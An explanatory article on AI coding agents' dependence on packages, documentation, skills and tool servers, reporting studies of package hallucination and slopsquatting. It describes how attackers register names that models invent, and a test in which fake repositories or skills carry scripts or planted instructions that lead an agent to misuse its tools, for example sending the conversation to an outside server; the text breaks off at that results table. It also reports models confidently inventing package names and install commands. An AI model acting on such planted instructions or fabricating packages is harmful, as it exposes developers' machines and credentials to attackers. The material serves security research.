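# AI agents relying on libraries, documentation and tools written by other AI systems

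## What an AI agent takes from others when it writes software

An AI coding agent is a large language model that carries out programming tasks by planning, editing files, running commands and reading the output in a loop until it judges the task complete. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses.

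An agent does not write most of the code that runs in a finished program. Like human programmers, agents build on libraries published by others. They also read documentation, follow written instructions and call outside tools. More and more of this material comes from other AI systems, and agents usually inspect very little of it before using it.

A small job shows where an agent has to trust what others have written. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a Python program that extracts the tables from a folder of PDF reports and saves them as spreadsheets.

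### The name and the registry

PDF is a complicated format, so the agent will look for a package, which is code that someone has published under a name so that others can install it with one command. A package that a program needs is called a dependency of that program. The agent might propose pdfplumber, which reads PDFs, and pandas, which handles tables. Both are real packages, but the names usually come from the model's memory of its training data, and models sometimes invent a name that no package has at that moment. Papers call this a package hallucination.

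Agents often add outside packages when they start a project from scratch. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three agents the same fifty tasks in four programming languages. Some tasks needed only the standard library, the code that ships with the language, yet Claude Code declared at least one outside package in about 92% of those. Agents add packages much less often to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that they added a new dependency in only 1.3% of pull requests, the proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. An existing project already has most of the libraries it needs, which probably explains much of the gap.

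To get the packages, the agent runs `pip install pdfplumber pandas`. The installer, pip, looks the names up in a registry, a public service that stores packages and serves them by name. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. The command fails if PyPI has no package by that name, so when a download starts, the agent has learned only that somebody registered the name.

Registering a package name is easy. *Package management namespaces* (2026) explains that PyPI, RubyGems (for Ruby) and crates.io (for Rust) each have one global pool of names, given out first come, first served. PyPI alone holds over 600,000 projects, and the short, obvious names went long ago, some of them to projects since abandoned. PyPI's *Common questions* says that a newcomer needs a verified email address and two-factor login. It also gives four main reasons why PyPI may refuse a name: it clashes with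 a standard-library module, it looks too much like an existing project, the administrators have prohibited it, or another user already holds it without having released anything. None of these concerns what the code does. No reviewer reads a first upload before it goes live, though administrators can quarantine a project afterwards. When an owner deletes a project, any other user can take its name, so a name that belonged to a sound package when the model's training data was written may belong to someone else today.

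npm's position is similar. It forbids reserving names for later use but does not go looking for offenders, and npm's *Dispute Resolution* warns that a name being in use does not mean npm considers it valid.

### Install names and import names

Once the package is installed, the agent's code has to import it, and the import name can differ from the install name. For example, a developer installs the image-processing library OpenCV as `opencv-python` but loads it with `import cv2`. In the PDF job, pdfplumber depends on an imaging library that is installed as Pillow and imported as PIL.

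A Python package's name on PyPI usually matches its import name, but only by convention. PyPI doesn't enforce a link between them, so the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that someone who sees `import foo` in code cannot safely install whatever PyPI offers as `foo`. That package may be unrelated or malicious. Several packages can also provide the same import name.

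Error messages make the install name and the import name easier to confuse, because they use "package" or "module" without specifying which name is meant. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What's the difference between a distribution package and an import package?* explains that pip's error about not finding a package refers to the install name, while Python's "No module named" error refers to the import name. An agent that reads "No module named cv2" and runs `pip install cv2` has confused the two.

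Human developers often install packages under the wrong name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that `sklearn`, a deprecated placeholder on PyPI, still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who want scikit-learn, the machine-learning library that they import as `sklearn`. The placeholder is harmless and directs users to scikit-learn, but PyPI's rules don't guarantee that a mistaken name will lead to a harmless package.

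### What the install command brings in

Installing a package can run its code as well as copy its files. The *Secure installs* page of pip's documentation states that, by default, pip does not check for remote tampering and "involves running arbitrary code from distributions." The code runs during installation when pip has to build the package from source. A developer can prevent this by accepting only prebuilt files.

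Prebuilt files block only one of the points at which a package can run code. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four, including one when a program imports the package and two each time Python starts. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a package for calling language models, used a startup file that ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use litellm, and sent cloud credentials to an attacker's server. Six weeks later, a compromised release of the package lightning ran malicious code when it was imported.

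npm has since tightened its defaults. From version 12, released in July 2026, it no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). That helps most where someone looks at a package between installing it and using it. An agent typically imports the package a few seconds later, to run the tests, and the code gets its chance then.

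The command also fetches transitive dependencies, which are packages the program needs only because other packages need them. In Vangala and Malik's example, a request for pandas alone installs six packages: pandas, numpy and four small libraries for dates, time zones and compatibility. Across the working projects in their study, the installed set averaged about twice the size of the agent's original list in Python, four times in Java and eleven times in JavaScript. In JavaScript, about 62% of the packages that a program loaded while running were missing from the original list, although the prompt required every transitive dependency by name and exact version.

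### Versions and lockfiles

The agent records its choices in a manifest, a file such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json` that lists the packages the program needs. An entry can fix one exact version (`requests==2.31.0`) or allow a range (`requests>=2.31.0`). With a range, two people who install the program a month apart may get different code.

A model's memory of package versions goes out of date because new releases continue after its training data ends. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, had two agents each carry out 60 small tasks three times, across six package systems, and counted an entry as stale if it excluded the newest release. Among the runs that declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a stale entry in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Neither agent produced one in any PyPI or npm run, because both mostly added packages with commands that fetch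 the current version from the registry. In GitHub Actions, a service for automated build steps that has no such command, each agent produced a stale entry in all 30 runs. So the PDF program will probably start with current versions, more because of the tooling than the model's memory.

A lockfile fixes the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, including dependencies of dependencies. It often also records a hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. In pip's strictest mode, installation stops unless every dependency has an exact version and a hash. This guarantees that later installs use the same packages as the first, including any that were bad choices.

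Sharma and colleagues treat an open version range as good practice because it admits security fixes as soon as they come out, but such a range would also have let in the malicious litellm release on the day it appeared.

### Instructions and tools

To write code that uses pdfplumber, the agent needs to know which function returns a table, what arguments that function takes, and what happens when a table runs over two pages. It may work from memory or read the project's README and documentation. Either way, it relies on someone's description of the code rather than the code itself.

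The agent also receives some written material without searching for it. A context file, such as `AGENTS.md`, is kept in the developer's repository and explains to agents how the project works. It might give the command that runs the tests or a rule against adding dependencies without asking. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. A skill for PDFs might recommend one library for tables and another for scanned pages. The agent then uses the packages that the skill's author chose.

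A tool server offers functions that the agent can call, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. For the PDF job, a server might offer `extract_tables` with a sentence on what it does. The agent picks the function based on that sentence. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the agent cannot read its code, and the operator can change the code without changing the description.

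All of this text enters the model's input alongside the developer's request. How strongly it affects the choice of packages is still an open question. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment to measure this, including whether a prohibition in a context file works better than a stated preference, but has no results yet.

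### Three kinds of fault

Finally the agent runs the tests. Whether they reveal a problem depends a good deal on what kind of problem it is.

An agent may rely on a package, version or function that does not exist, such as a function it wrongly believes pdfplumber has. It may also rely on something that exists but is wrong or poor, such as an unrelated package with a similar name (tabula instead of the PDF library tabula-py), a release with a known security hole, or documentation for an older version. Or it may rely on something that somebody built or altered to do harm. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) uses a related division into fabricated, misleading and outdated references, which classifies the mistakes that models make. Deliberate harm also involves an attacker, who may exploit such a mistake or attack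 a package that the agent chose correctly.

Code that uses a package, module or function that does not exist usually produces an error. pip cannot find the package, Python cannot find the module, or the program stops at the line that calls the missing function (provided the tests reach that line). Such errors are common on a first attempt. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, ran 300 agent-written projects on clean machines, and 68.3% worked as delivered. Missing packages caused some of the failures, but ordinary coding mistakes caused most. An agent that sees the error can usually fix it. In the later experiment by Vangala and Malik, only 18% of Claude Code's Java projects ran at the first attempt, but all of them ran after the agent received up to ten rounds of error messages.

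Wrong or poor-quality dependencies are much harder to notice. If a table extractor drops the last row of every page, and the agent wrote its tests around a one-page sample, all the tests pass. Tests can also miss security holes, because a vulnerable version can still do its job perfectly. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in real pull requests. Of the versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, against 1.64% for humans. A patched version was already available for most of the vulnerable versions the agents chose. The humans may have been doing different work, so the comparison is loose.

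Hostile code is silent on purpose. The litellm payload would have done its author little good if it had broken people's programs.

One kind of fault can also turn into another without any change by the agent. Running `pip install` with an invented package name fails while no package has that name. If someone later registers the name, a practice known as slopsquatting, the same command succeeds and runs the registrant's code. The repair loop adds to the problem because an agent that sees the error "No module named" looks for something to install under that name.

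### Why agents differ from human developers

Human developers, like agents, rarely read the code of their dependencies. But Bagmar and Saraf argue that developers happen to pause before pressing enter, and may then notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. Agents install packages faster than that, with the developer's own permissions. Whether a person still sees the command before it runs depends on the harness and its settings. Claude Code asks for approval in its standard mode, while the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex run commands without asking if the user starts them with that option.

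Agents also tend to do what a setup document tells them, although they do catch some errors. The agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested corrected obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but they seldom questioned where a package came from if the project's files named the source. Agents do not always follow advice, however. In one transcript, Sharma and colleagues found that DeepSeek had seen the newest release of a database library but chosen an older one "for predictability".

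The last difference is scale. One model serves many developers, so its habits could put the same library, or the same mistake, into many programs. The evidence that a model keeps choosing the same packages is fairly weak. When Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each task, it never produced three identical lists of packages. It typically chose five or six different packages across the three runs of a Python task, and usually no package appeared in all three. Version numbers written from memory look more uniform. DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the Java testing library junit-jupiter in all three runs of one task, when the current release was 6.1.3. Both agents in the experiment also wrote old version labels in every GitHub Actions run, such as v4 of a standard component that had reached v7. This evidence suggests that shared mistakes are most likely where an agent writes a detail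 from memory and no tool looks it up.

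## Packages and functions that do not exist

Models often write package names from memory. A model generates a name as it does any other text, a few characters at a time, picking pieces that are likely to follow what came before. This process does not check whether the name is in a package registry. The name "pandas" appears so often in training data that the likely continuation is the real name. For a less common task, the likely continuation may be a plausible name that no package has.

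### How a model arrives at an invented name

Some invented package names follow the naming pattern of real ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which had to write shared setup code for tracing and metrics. Its code loaded three npm packages from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. Two exist, including `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, whose name gives a kind of data and then a destination. The third, `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, follows the same pattern with a different kind of data and destination, but nobody has published it.

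A model can also join parts of two real names. In another of Churilov's examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested `@js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader`. `@js-bits` is a real scope, a prefix that npm reserves for one owner, but npm has a `coverage-istanbul-loader` under a different scope, `@jsdevtools`.

Other names are valid in code but don't match a package that can be installed. Code for the web framework Ember imports a module as `@ember/service`, but Ember ships that module inside its main package, so there is nothing to install under that name. Tutorials cause similar confusion when they refer to a package by its import name or a nickname. Churilov suggests that models from different companies pick up the same wrong names because the companies collect much the same public text.

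Sometimes the invented name comes from the prompt. Li and Gao took the names that four older models had invented and compared them with the words in the prompts. For a little over half of the names, the prompt contained a word with a similar meaning. For 5% to 11%, depending on the model, the name was itself a word from the prompt.

Li and Gao's models also invented far more names when the prompt asked for a package. For Python, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8.36% on plain programming questions to 37.09% when the prompt asked for a package with example code. Many programming questions need no package, but a request for one is hard to answer without giving a name. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, points out in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM) that developers rarely train models to say that they don't know. He expects models to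 invent more when they work with companies' private code, which they have never seen. *Library Hallucinations in LLMs* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies minor typos and time-related requests as other triggers for invented names.

If a request names a package that doesn't exist, the model may accept it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests 17 models on such requests. In one, a developer on a deadline wants to use a nonexistent npm package to load settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest error rate in the study, accepted a false name for a tool that cleans user-supplied HTML and attributed the tool to Microsoft.

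An agent can pick up a false name like this from a README or bug report that another model wrote, even if its user made no mistake.

### The 2024 measurements

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models two sets of prompts. One set was popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. For the other, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

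The packages a program needs are hard to identify from its code alone, because import names and install names can differ. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected any install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output, and also asked each model for the required packages, once given the generated code and once given the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 copy of the PyPI or npm index.

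The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package did not exist. The invented names included 205,474 different ones. The share of nonexistent packages averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

To test whether invented names were random errors, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. Of the names, 43% appeared again in all ten runs and 39% in none. Restricting the models to their most probable continuations slightly raised the rate of invented names, so in many cases the false name seems to be the model's best guess. A name that recurs is also more useful to an attacker who wants to register it.

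Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two character changes of a real package's name, and nearly half were at least six changes away. Deleted packages explained only 0.17% of them. Confusion between languages explained more, since 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

The models could often recognise invented names afterwards. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four of them whether a given name was a valid Python package, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. So a model can invent a package name even when it has some information about which names are real.

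### The 2026 replication

Churilov reran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, with one answer per prompt and 199,840 answers in total. The figures below come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, and replace all earlier ones.

This time the names came from install commands and import statements in the answers. Churilov looked up each Python name through two separate interfaces to the live PyPI registry, and each JavaScript name in the live npm registry and in deps.dev, an independent package database. A name counted as absent only if both lookups found nothing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Some names might have gained a package between April and November, so Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. If the package came later, the name still counted as invented.

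The table's first three columns of figures show invented names as a share of all package mentions. The last column shows the share of answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
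| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention but the lowest per answer. It returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an empty answer can't contain an invented name. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

All five rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%. This suggests that the best models have improved little, while the open model DeepSeek V3.2 has caught up with the commercial ones. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages, and Li and Gao's results show how much a direct request can raise the rate. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

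Small open models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Nearly half of the packages named by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not exist.

Every model in Churilov's study had a higher measured rate of invented packages in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov tentatively attributes this to Python's less regular package naming, which gives a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement. JavaScript code normally loads an npm package by its install name, but a Python package's import name can differ from its install name, so Churilov matched the two using a list of about 1,157 common import names. A real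 package whose names differ counts as invented if it isn't on the list, which can only raise the Python figure.

The names that the models invented overlapped considerably. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names both had invented by the number at least one had invented, a ratio called Jaccard similarity. The mean was 0.219, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 36% of their names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap at 0.342, sharing 344 of 1,005 names.

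All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Some of this high share is inevitable, since a name has to be fairly common to turn up for all five models, but a short list still covers a large part of the problem. In the 2024 study, 81% of invented names came from only one model, but that study included many weaker models that produced a wide variety of names.

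Just over half of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package, and 81 are within two. This seems to conflict with Spracklen and colleagues' finding that few invented names are near misses, but PyPI and npm together now hold about five million names, so an invented name is more likely than before to resemble a real one by chance.

### Why the earlier figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and listed 127 shared names, 53 of which outsiders could register. These numbers were widely quoted. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), a news item on the site of the security company Secure.com, repeated the 127 and the 53 in July. Version 4 of the paper replaces all of these figures but gives no new count of registrable names, because PyPI's security team had reviewed the old list and the list has since changed.

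One main error was checking the names against the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published, which were older than the April runs, so packages registered in the meantime appeared not to exist. The other was treating correct import names as false package names. The old count also included strings that no registry would accept as names, such as those containing spaces.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, these corrections cut the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed mentions, 189 were correct import names, 51 were existing packages, 44 were invalid names, 11 were names whose status Churilov couldn't settle, and one was a spelling variant of a real package. Rates fell by about a fifth for every model.

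The count of 127 shared names was wrong even by the old method, because the stored data contained 139. Of those 139, 26 came only from correct import statements. The broader findings still held, including the higher rate for Python and the large set of shared names.

### A rate near zero

In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, by contrast, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found no invented packages. They gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that make heavy use of libraries. In the resulting 1,134 programs, only two imported names failed to match a PyPI package, `dateutil` and `cv2`, with 12 cases each. Both are correct import names for packages with different install names. After Hillah and colleagues added a table of 15 such pairs, no unmatched names remained.

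The choice of models doesn't explain the difference. Both 2026 studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Churilov's study, about 5.1% of its Python answers contained an invented name. At that rate, about ten of 189 answers would contain one, but Hillah and colleagues found none. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which had a rate of about 26% in Spracklen and colleagues' tests.

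The prompts explain much more. BigCodeBench tasks typically name a well-known library to use, so the model doesn't have to find one. The tasks that Spracklen and colleagues generated from package descriptions each describe what one package does, and the model has to come up with a package that fits. In Churilov's results, these prompts produced invented names in 4.8% to 5.4% of mentions, compared with 2.3% to 3.1% for the Stack Overflow questions.

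Hillah and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts that name obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 programs generated from them contained an invented import. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced one for 24 of the 100 prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 51. These figures mostly measure how readily a model accepts a doubtful name from the user, not how often it invents one unprompted.

Results also depend on what counts as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* would have reported 32.3% for Python instead of 24.7% if it had counted standard library modules, which need no installation. Li and Gao recorded a PHP rate of 74.4% for one small Llama model, mainly because PHP's registry requires a vendor's name before the package name and models often omit it. Estimates can differ widely even for the same model. Spracklen and colleagues measured 4.05% for GPT-4, while an earlier blog post by the researcher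 Lanyado reported 22.2%.

Churilov's rule accounts for the risk that a model puts a correct import name in an install command. The name doesn't count as invented if it appears only in import statements, but it may still count as invented if the model also gave it as the package to install.

Together, the two 2026 studies suggest that the rate is probably below 1% when a task names a well-known library, and several percent when the model has to find a specialised package itself. Neither study's prompts are a representative sample of what people ask agents to do, so the average in real use could be anywhere between those figures.

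### Agents that can look names up

All of these rates come from single answers by models that had no access to a registry. An agent can search PyPI before it chooses a package, or run the install command and read the error. Churilov leaves agents out of the study for this reason and notes that retrieval could eliminate invented packages.

There is some evidence that tools help. *Slopsquatting*, by the security vendor Trend Micro (TrendAI), reports that invented packages are less common with agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a version of the Cursor editor that validates names through tool servers. They still occur, according to the report, because even live validation misses some cases.

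If an agent learns that a package name is invented only when the install fails, and then switches to a real package, the finished project contains no trace of the invented name. The failed install was still an opening for slopsquatting. Counting invented names in finished projects therefore misses some of the risk, and a better measure would cover every install command the agent ran.

Vangala and colleagues tested 300 finished projects written by agents and found that 13% did not declare every package the code needed. Leaving out a real package is less serious than inventing one, but it can lead to an invented package if the agent then guesses the install name from the import name.

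The models in these studies are also getting old. Sharma and colleagues tested newer models as working agents, but measured outdated versions rather than invented names. Churilov's 3.6% to 5.0% is therefore at best a rough guide to how often a current agent would propose an invented name if it didn't look anything up.

### Functions and parameters

Models make the same kind of mistake inside real packages. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to use LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, to write a program that answers questions about a PDF. The roughly 60-line program used the right components, but three of its import statements failed because LangChain had moved the components they referred to into other modules since the model learned about them.

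Majdoub and colleagues checked 100 programs that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written for LangChain and similar frameworks. They found 228 library-related errors, spread across 84 of the programs. Only 28 of these errors, in 25 programs, involved invented components, such as an attempt to import a nonexistent `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's package. In 93 cases the program tried to import a real component from the wrong place, and in 79 it used a component without importing it. The rest were 17 outdated imports and 11 unused ones, though unused imports usually break nothing.

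The 84% is therefore not an estimate of how often models invent things. It also applies only to frameworks that Majdoub and colleagues chose because the frameworks change quickly. Still, it shows a difference between wrong imports and invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that deleted packages explain almost none of the invented names. A wrong import, however, was often correct a year or two earlier, because maintainers move and rename components within a package all the time.

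In a second test with 300 tasks, GPT-5 made the fewest library-related errors of five models, 168 compared with 339 for Llama 3. But Majdoub and colleagues counted 28 inventions for GPT-5 and only 20 for Mistral, which made far more errors overall. Better general knowledge of libraries evidently doesn't reduce inventions at the same rate as other mistakes.

An invented parameter, unlike an invented function, may cause no error. Python normally raises an error when code passes a named argument that the function doesn't accept, but JavaScript functions often take their settings as a single object and ignore any entry they don't recognise. If a model invents a setting meant to make an HTML filter stricter, the program may run normally with the filter no stricter than before.

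### Links, accounts and versions

Software also relies on code from outside the package registries. A web page can load a script directly from an address, and an automated build can use plugins from other people's GitHub accounts. Li and Gao checked these references in answers from the four models they tested, two from OpenAI and two based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Between 6% and 18% of the GitHub accounts in the generated code did not exist, depending on the model. About 2% to 3% of the web domains were invented or had expired. One expired domain, which anyone could buy, had been associated with a real JavaScript package that still had 433 downloads a week.

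Links to a working domain can also fail. For 13% to 23% of the outside resources, mostly scripts and style sheets, the server responded but the file wasn't there. An attacker can't easily exploit such a link without controlling the domain, but a page that depends on the file may break.

The results were worst for GitHub Actions plugins, where between 70% and 96% of those that Li and Gao extracted did not exist. This is presumably a share of distinct plugins rather than of all mentions, because most build files start with the same few real plugins. One of the Llama models placed 26 plugins under a single account that nobody had created. Li and Gao judged that, across the four models, attackers could take over between 15% and 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins.

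Models also specified nonexistent versions of real plugins. Depending on the model, 2% to 9% of plugin versions did not exist, and the version numbers in Li and Gao's examples are all too high. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, specified version 23 of a plugin that had only reached version 3. A build with a nonexistent version stops immediately with an error. The outdated versions that Sharma and colleagues found are harder to notice, because an old version usually still exists, so the build can run without an error.

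## Registering the names that models invent

Slopsquatting is a danger only if attackers can predict which names models will invent and go to the trouble of registering them.

### How the attack works

Published threat models describe roughly the same sequence. An attacker asks one or more models programming questions, notes which nonexistent packages they name, and publishes harmful code under one of those names. Later, a developer, or an agent working for one, asks the same model or a related one a similar question, gets the same name, and installs the package.

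In Churilov's version, the attacker doesn't have to break into a registry, tamper with a model or know anything about the victims. Uploads are free, so the main expense is the models' answers, which cost Churilov about $1,160.

The attack depends on names that recur, as many did in Spracklen and colleagues' tests. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented would be more useful to an attacker, because one registration could reach customers of four AI companies. An attacker couldn't register all of them, though, because four of the 16 shared npm names are in a scope that the Ember project owns, where outsiders can't publish. Socket, a company that monitors open-source packages, judged the other 12 registrable. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's older list and found that PyPI's prohibited names and spelling rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration, but the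 team didn't tell Churilov which ones.

Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025. It combines "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea before it had a name. In late 2023, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did have a command called `huggingface-cli`, but it came in a package called `huggingface_hub`. As a test, Lanyado registered the unused name on PyPI with an empty package, which received more than 30,000 apparently genuine downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from people following the README of an Alibaba research project, which also gave the wrong command.

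### How often anyone registers an invented name

Lanyado's test showed that an invented name can attract installs, but it couldn't show whether attackers were registering such names. Churilov accidentally got a chance to investigate that.

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day the whole list went into a public code repository by mistake, along with an archived copy, and it stayed public until November 7. The other invented names never became public. If publishing a name attracts registrations, people should have registered more of the published names than of comparable unpublished ones.

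Churilov wrote down the analysis plan before checking any registry. The main analysis compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often they came up. In this comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, while two of the 101 unpublished names had.

This result rules out a large increase in registrations but not a small one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations among the published names to 2.5 points more. By Churilov's calculation, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raises the rate from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had tripled the rate from 1% to 3%, there would still have been about a 7% chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names.

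The exposure was also slight. Users downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and one person made a public copy of the repository. So the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen if a list of invented names circulated among attackers. Whether such a list circulates may not matter much, since an attacker can produce a similar one for about a thousand dollars.

Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1%) had a package about six months later. The share was practically the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). The median delay for the registered unpublished names was 89 days.

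It's hard to tell what these registrations mean. One carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package whose publisher described it as a reservation, and the single published name also held an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may be slopsquats, some may be names held by researchers or defenders, and some may be ordinary projects whose developers chose a plausible name that models also invented. The study has no control group of equally plausible names that no model invented, so the 1.1% can't be compared with the rate at which people register such names anyway.

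Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the test began. Thirteen were names of npm packages, which npm had already replaced with its own placeholders, so an agent that installs one today gets the placeholder. The other ten were PyPI names whose packages are gone.

These 23 cases have more than one possible explanation. An attacker may have registered a name because models suggested it, or a model may have learned the name from text written while the malicious package was live. An attacker and a model may also have independently arrived at the same near miss of a popular package's name. Whichever explanation is right, the models kept suggesting the names after the registries removed the malware, because removing a package from a registry doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

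### Repository owners and skills

Agents also fetch GitHub code repositories and skills for personal assistants by name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* and found far higher error rates than for packages.

A GitHub address has two parts, the owner and the repository, and people tend to remember only the repository. A user might tell an agent to "clone librepods" and leave it to work out that the owner is kavishdevar. Spira and colleagues asked six models, without web access, for the command to clone each of ten projects that had appeared on GitHub's trending list in the previous months, repeating each question 100 times. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of cases, and in 53 of the 60 model-project pairs they never gave the right one. For five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, the error rate was 0.9%.

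The gap arose because the old repositories appeared many times in the models' training data, while most of the new ones were created too late to be included. This differs from the package results, where the models were mostly writing code for jobs that well-known packages could do. Here the user asked for a specific repository that the model had no information about, and the model guessed without indicating that it lacked this information.

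Most of these wrong answers would not help an attacker. Many named a real account that had nothing to do with the project, and some contained a placeholder such as "username" that nobody can register. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named a nonexistent owner whose name anyone could have registered. This figure is the better one to compare with Churilov's rates, and it is still several times higher.

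Web search prevents most of these errors when the agent uses it. Spira and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on the command-line version of Cursor, with three models and several ways of phrasing the request. When the agent searched before cloning, 93.4% of the addresses were right, but 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address.

Whether an agent searches seems to depend on rather arbitrary details. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a project, but in 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, searching in 21% of runs when told to clone and 49% when asked for the command. In a separate test on the ten recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no errors, so it may have been searching when it needed to. Searching doesn't always help.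 For one project whose name collides with others, Gemini searched every time and was still wrong in 55% of runs.

Agents get the names of skills wrong for another reason. ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, lists more than 56,000 skills. Each has a display name that people see and a separate identifier that the installer uses, and the two can be quite different. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by display name, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose an identifier that belonged to no skill. Sometimes it dropped a word from the name, and sometimes it turned the display name into a plausible identifier. For the second most downloaded skill on the marketplace, four models chose the same wrong identifier in 38 of a combined 40 attempts.

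Spira and colleagues picked these 14 skills because their names make such mistakes likely. The rate of 127 in 140 therefore shows how consistently the mistake occurs with names like these, not how often it occurs with an ordinary skill.

### From a wrong name to a compromised machine

A package attack usually relies on the package's code. A fake repository or skill can also work through text, because the agent reads the files it fetches and may treat instructions in them as part of the job. Spira and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent fetched the wrong resource and how often it then did what the attacker wanted. They tested both a harmful script disguised as part of the project and written instructions that led the agent to misuse its own tools, for example by sending the conversation to an outside server.

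The percentages in the table combine both steps, fetching the fake and then acting on its content. A dash marks a combination that Spira and colleagues did not test.

| Product and model | Fetched the fake | Ran the script | Misused its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
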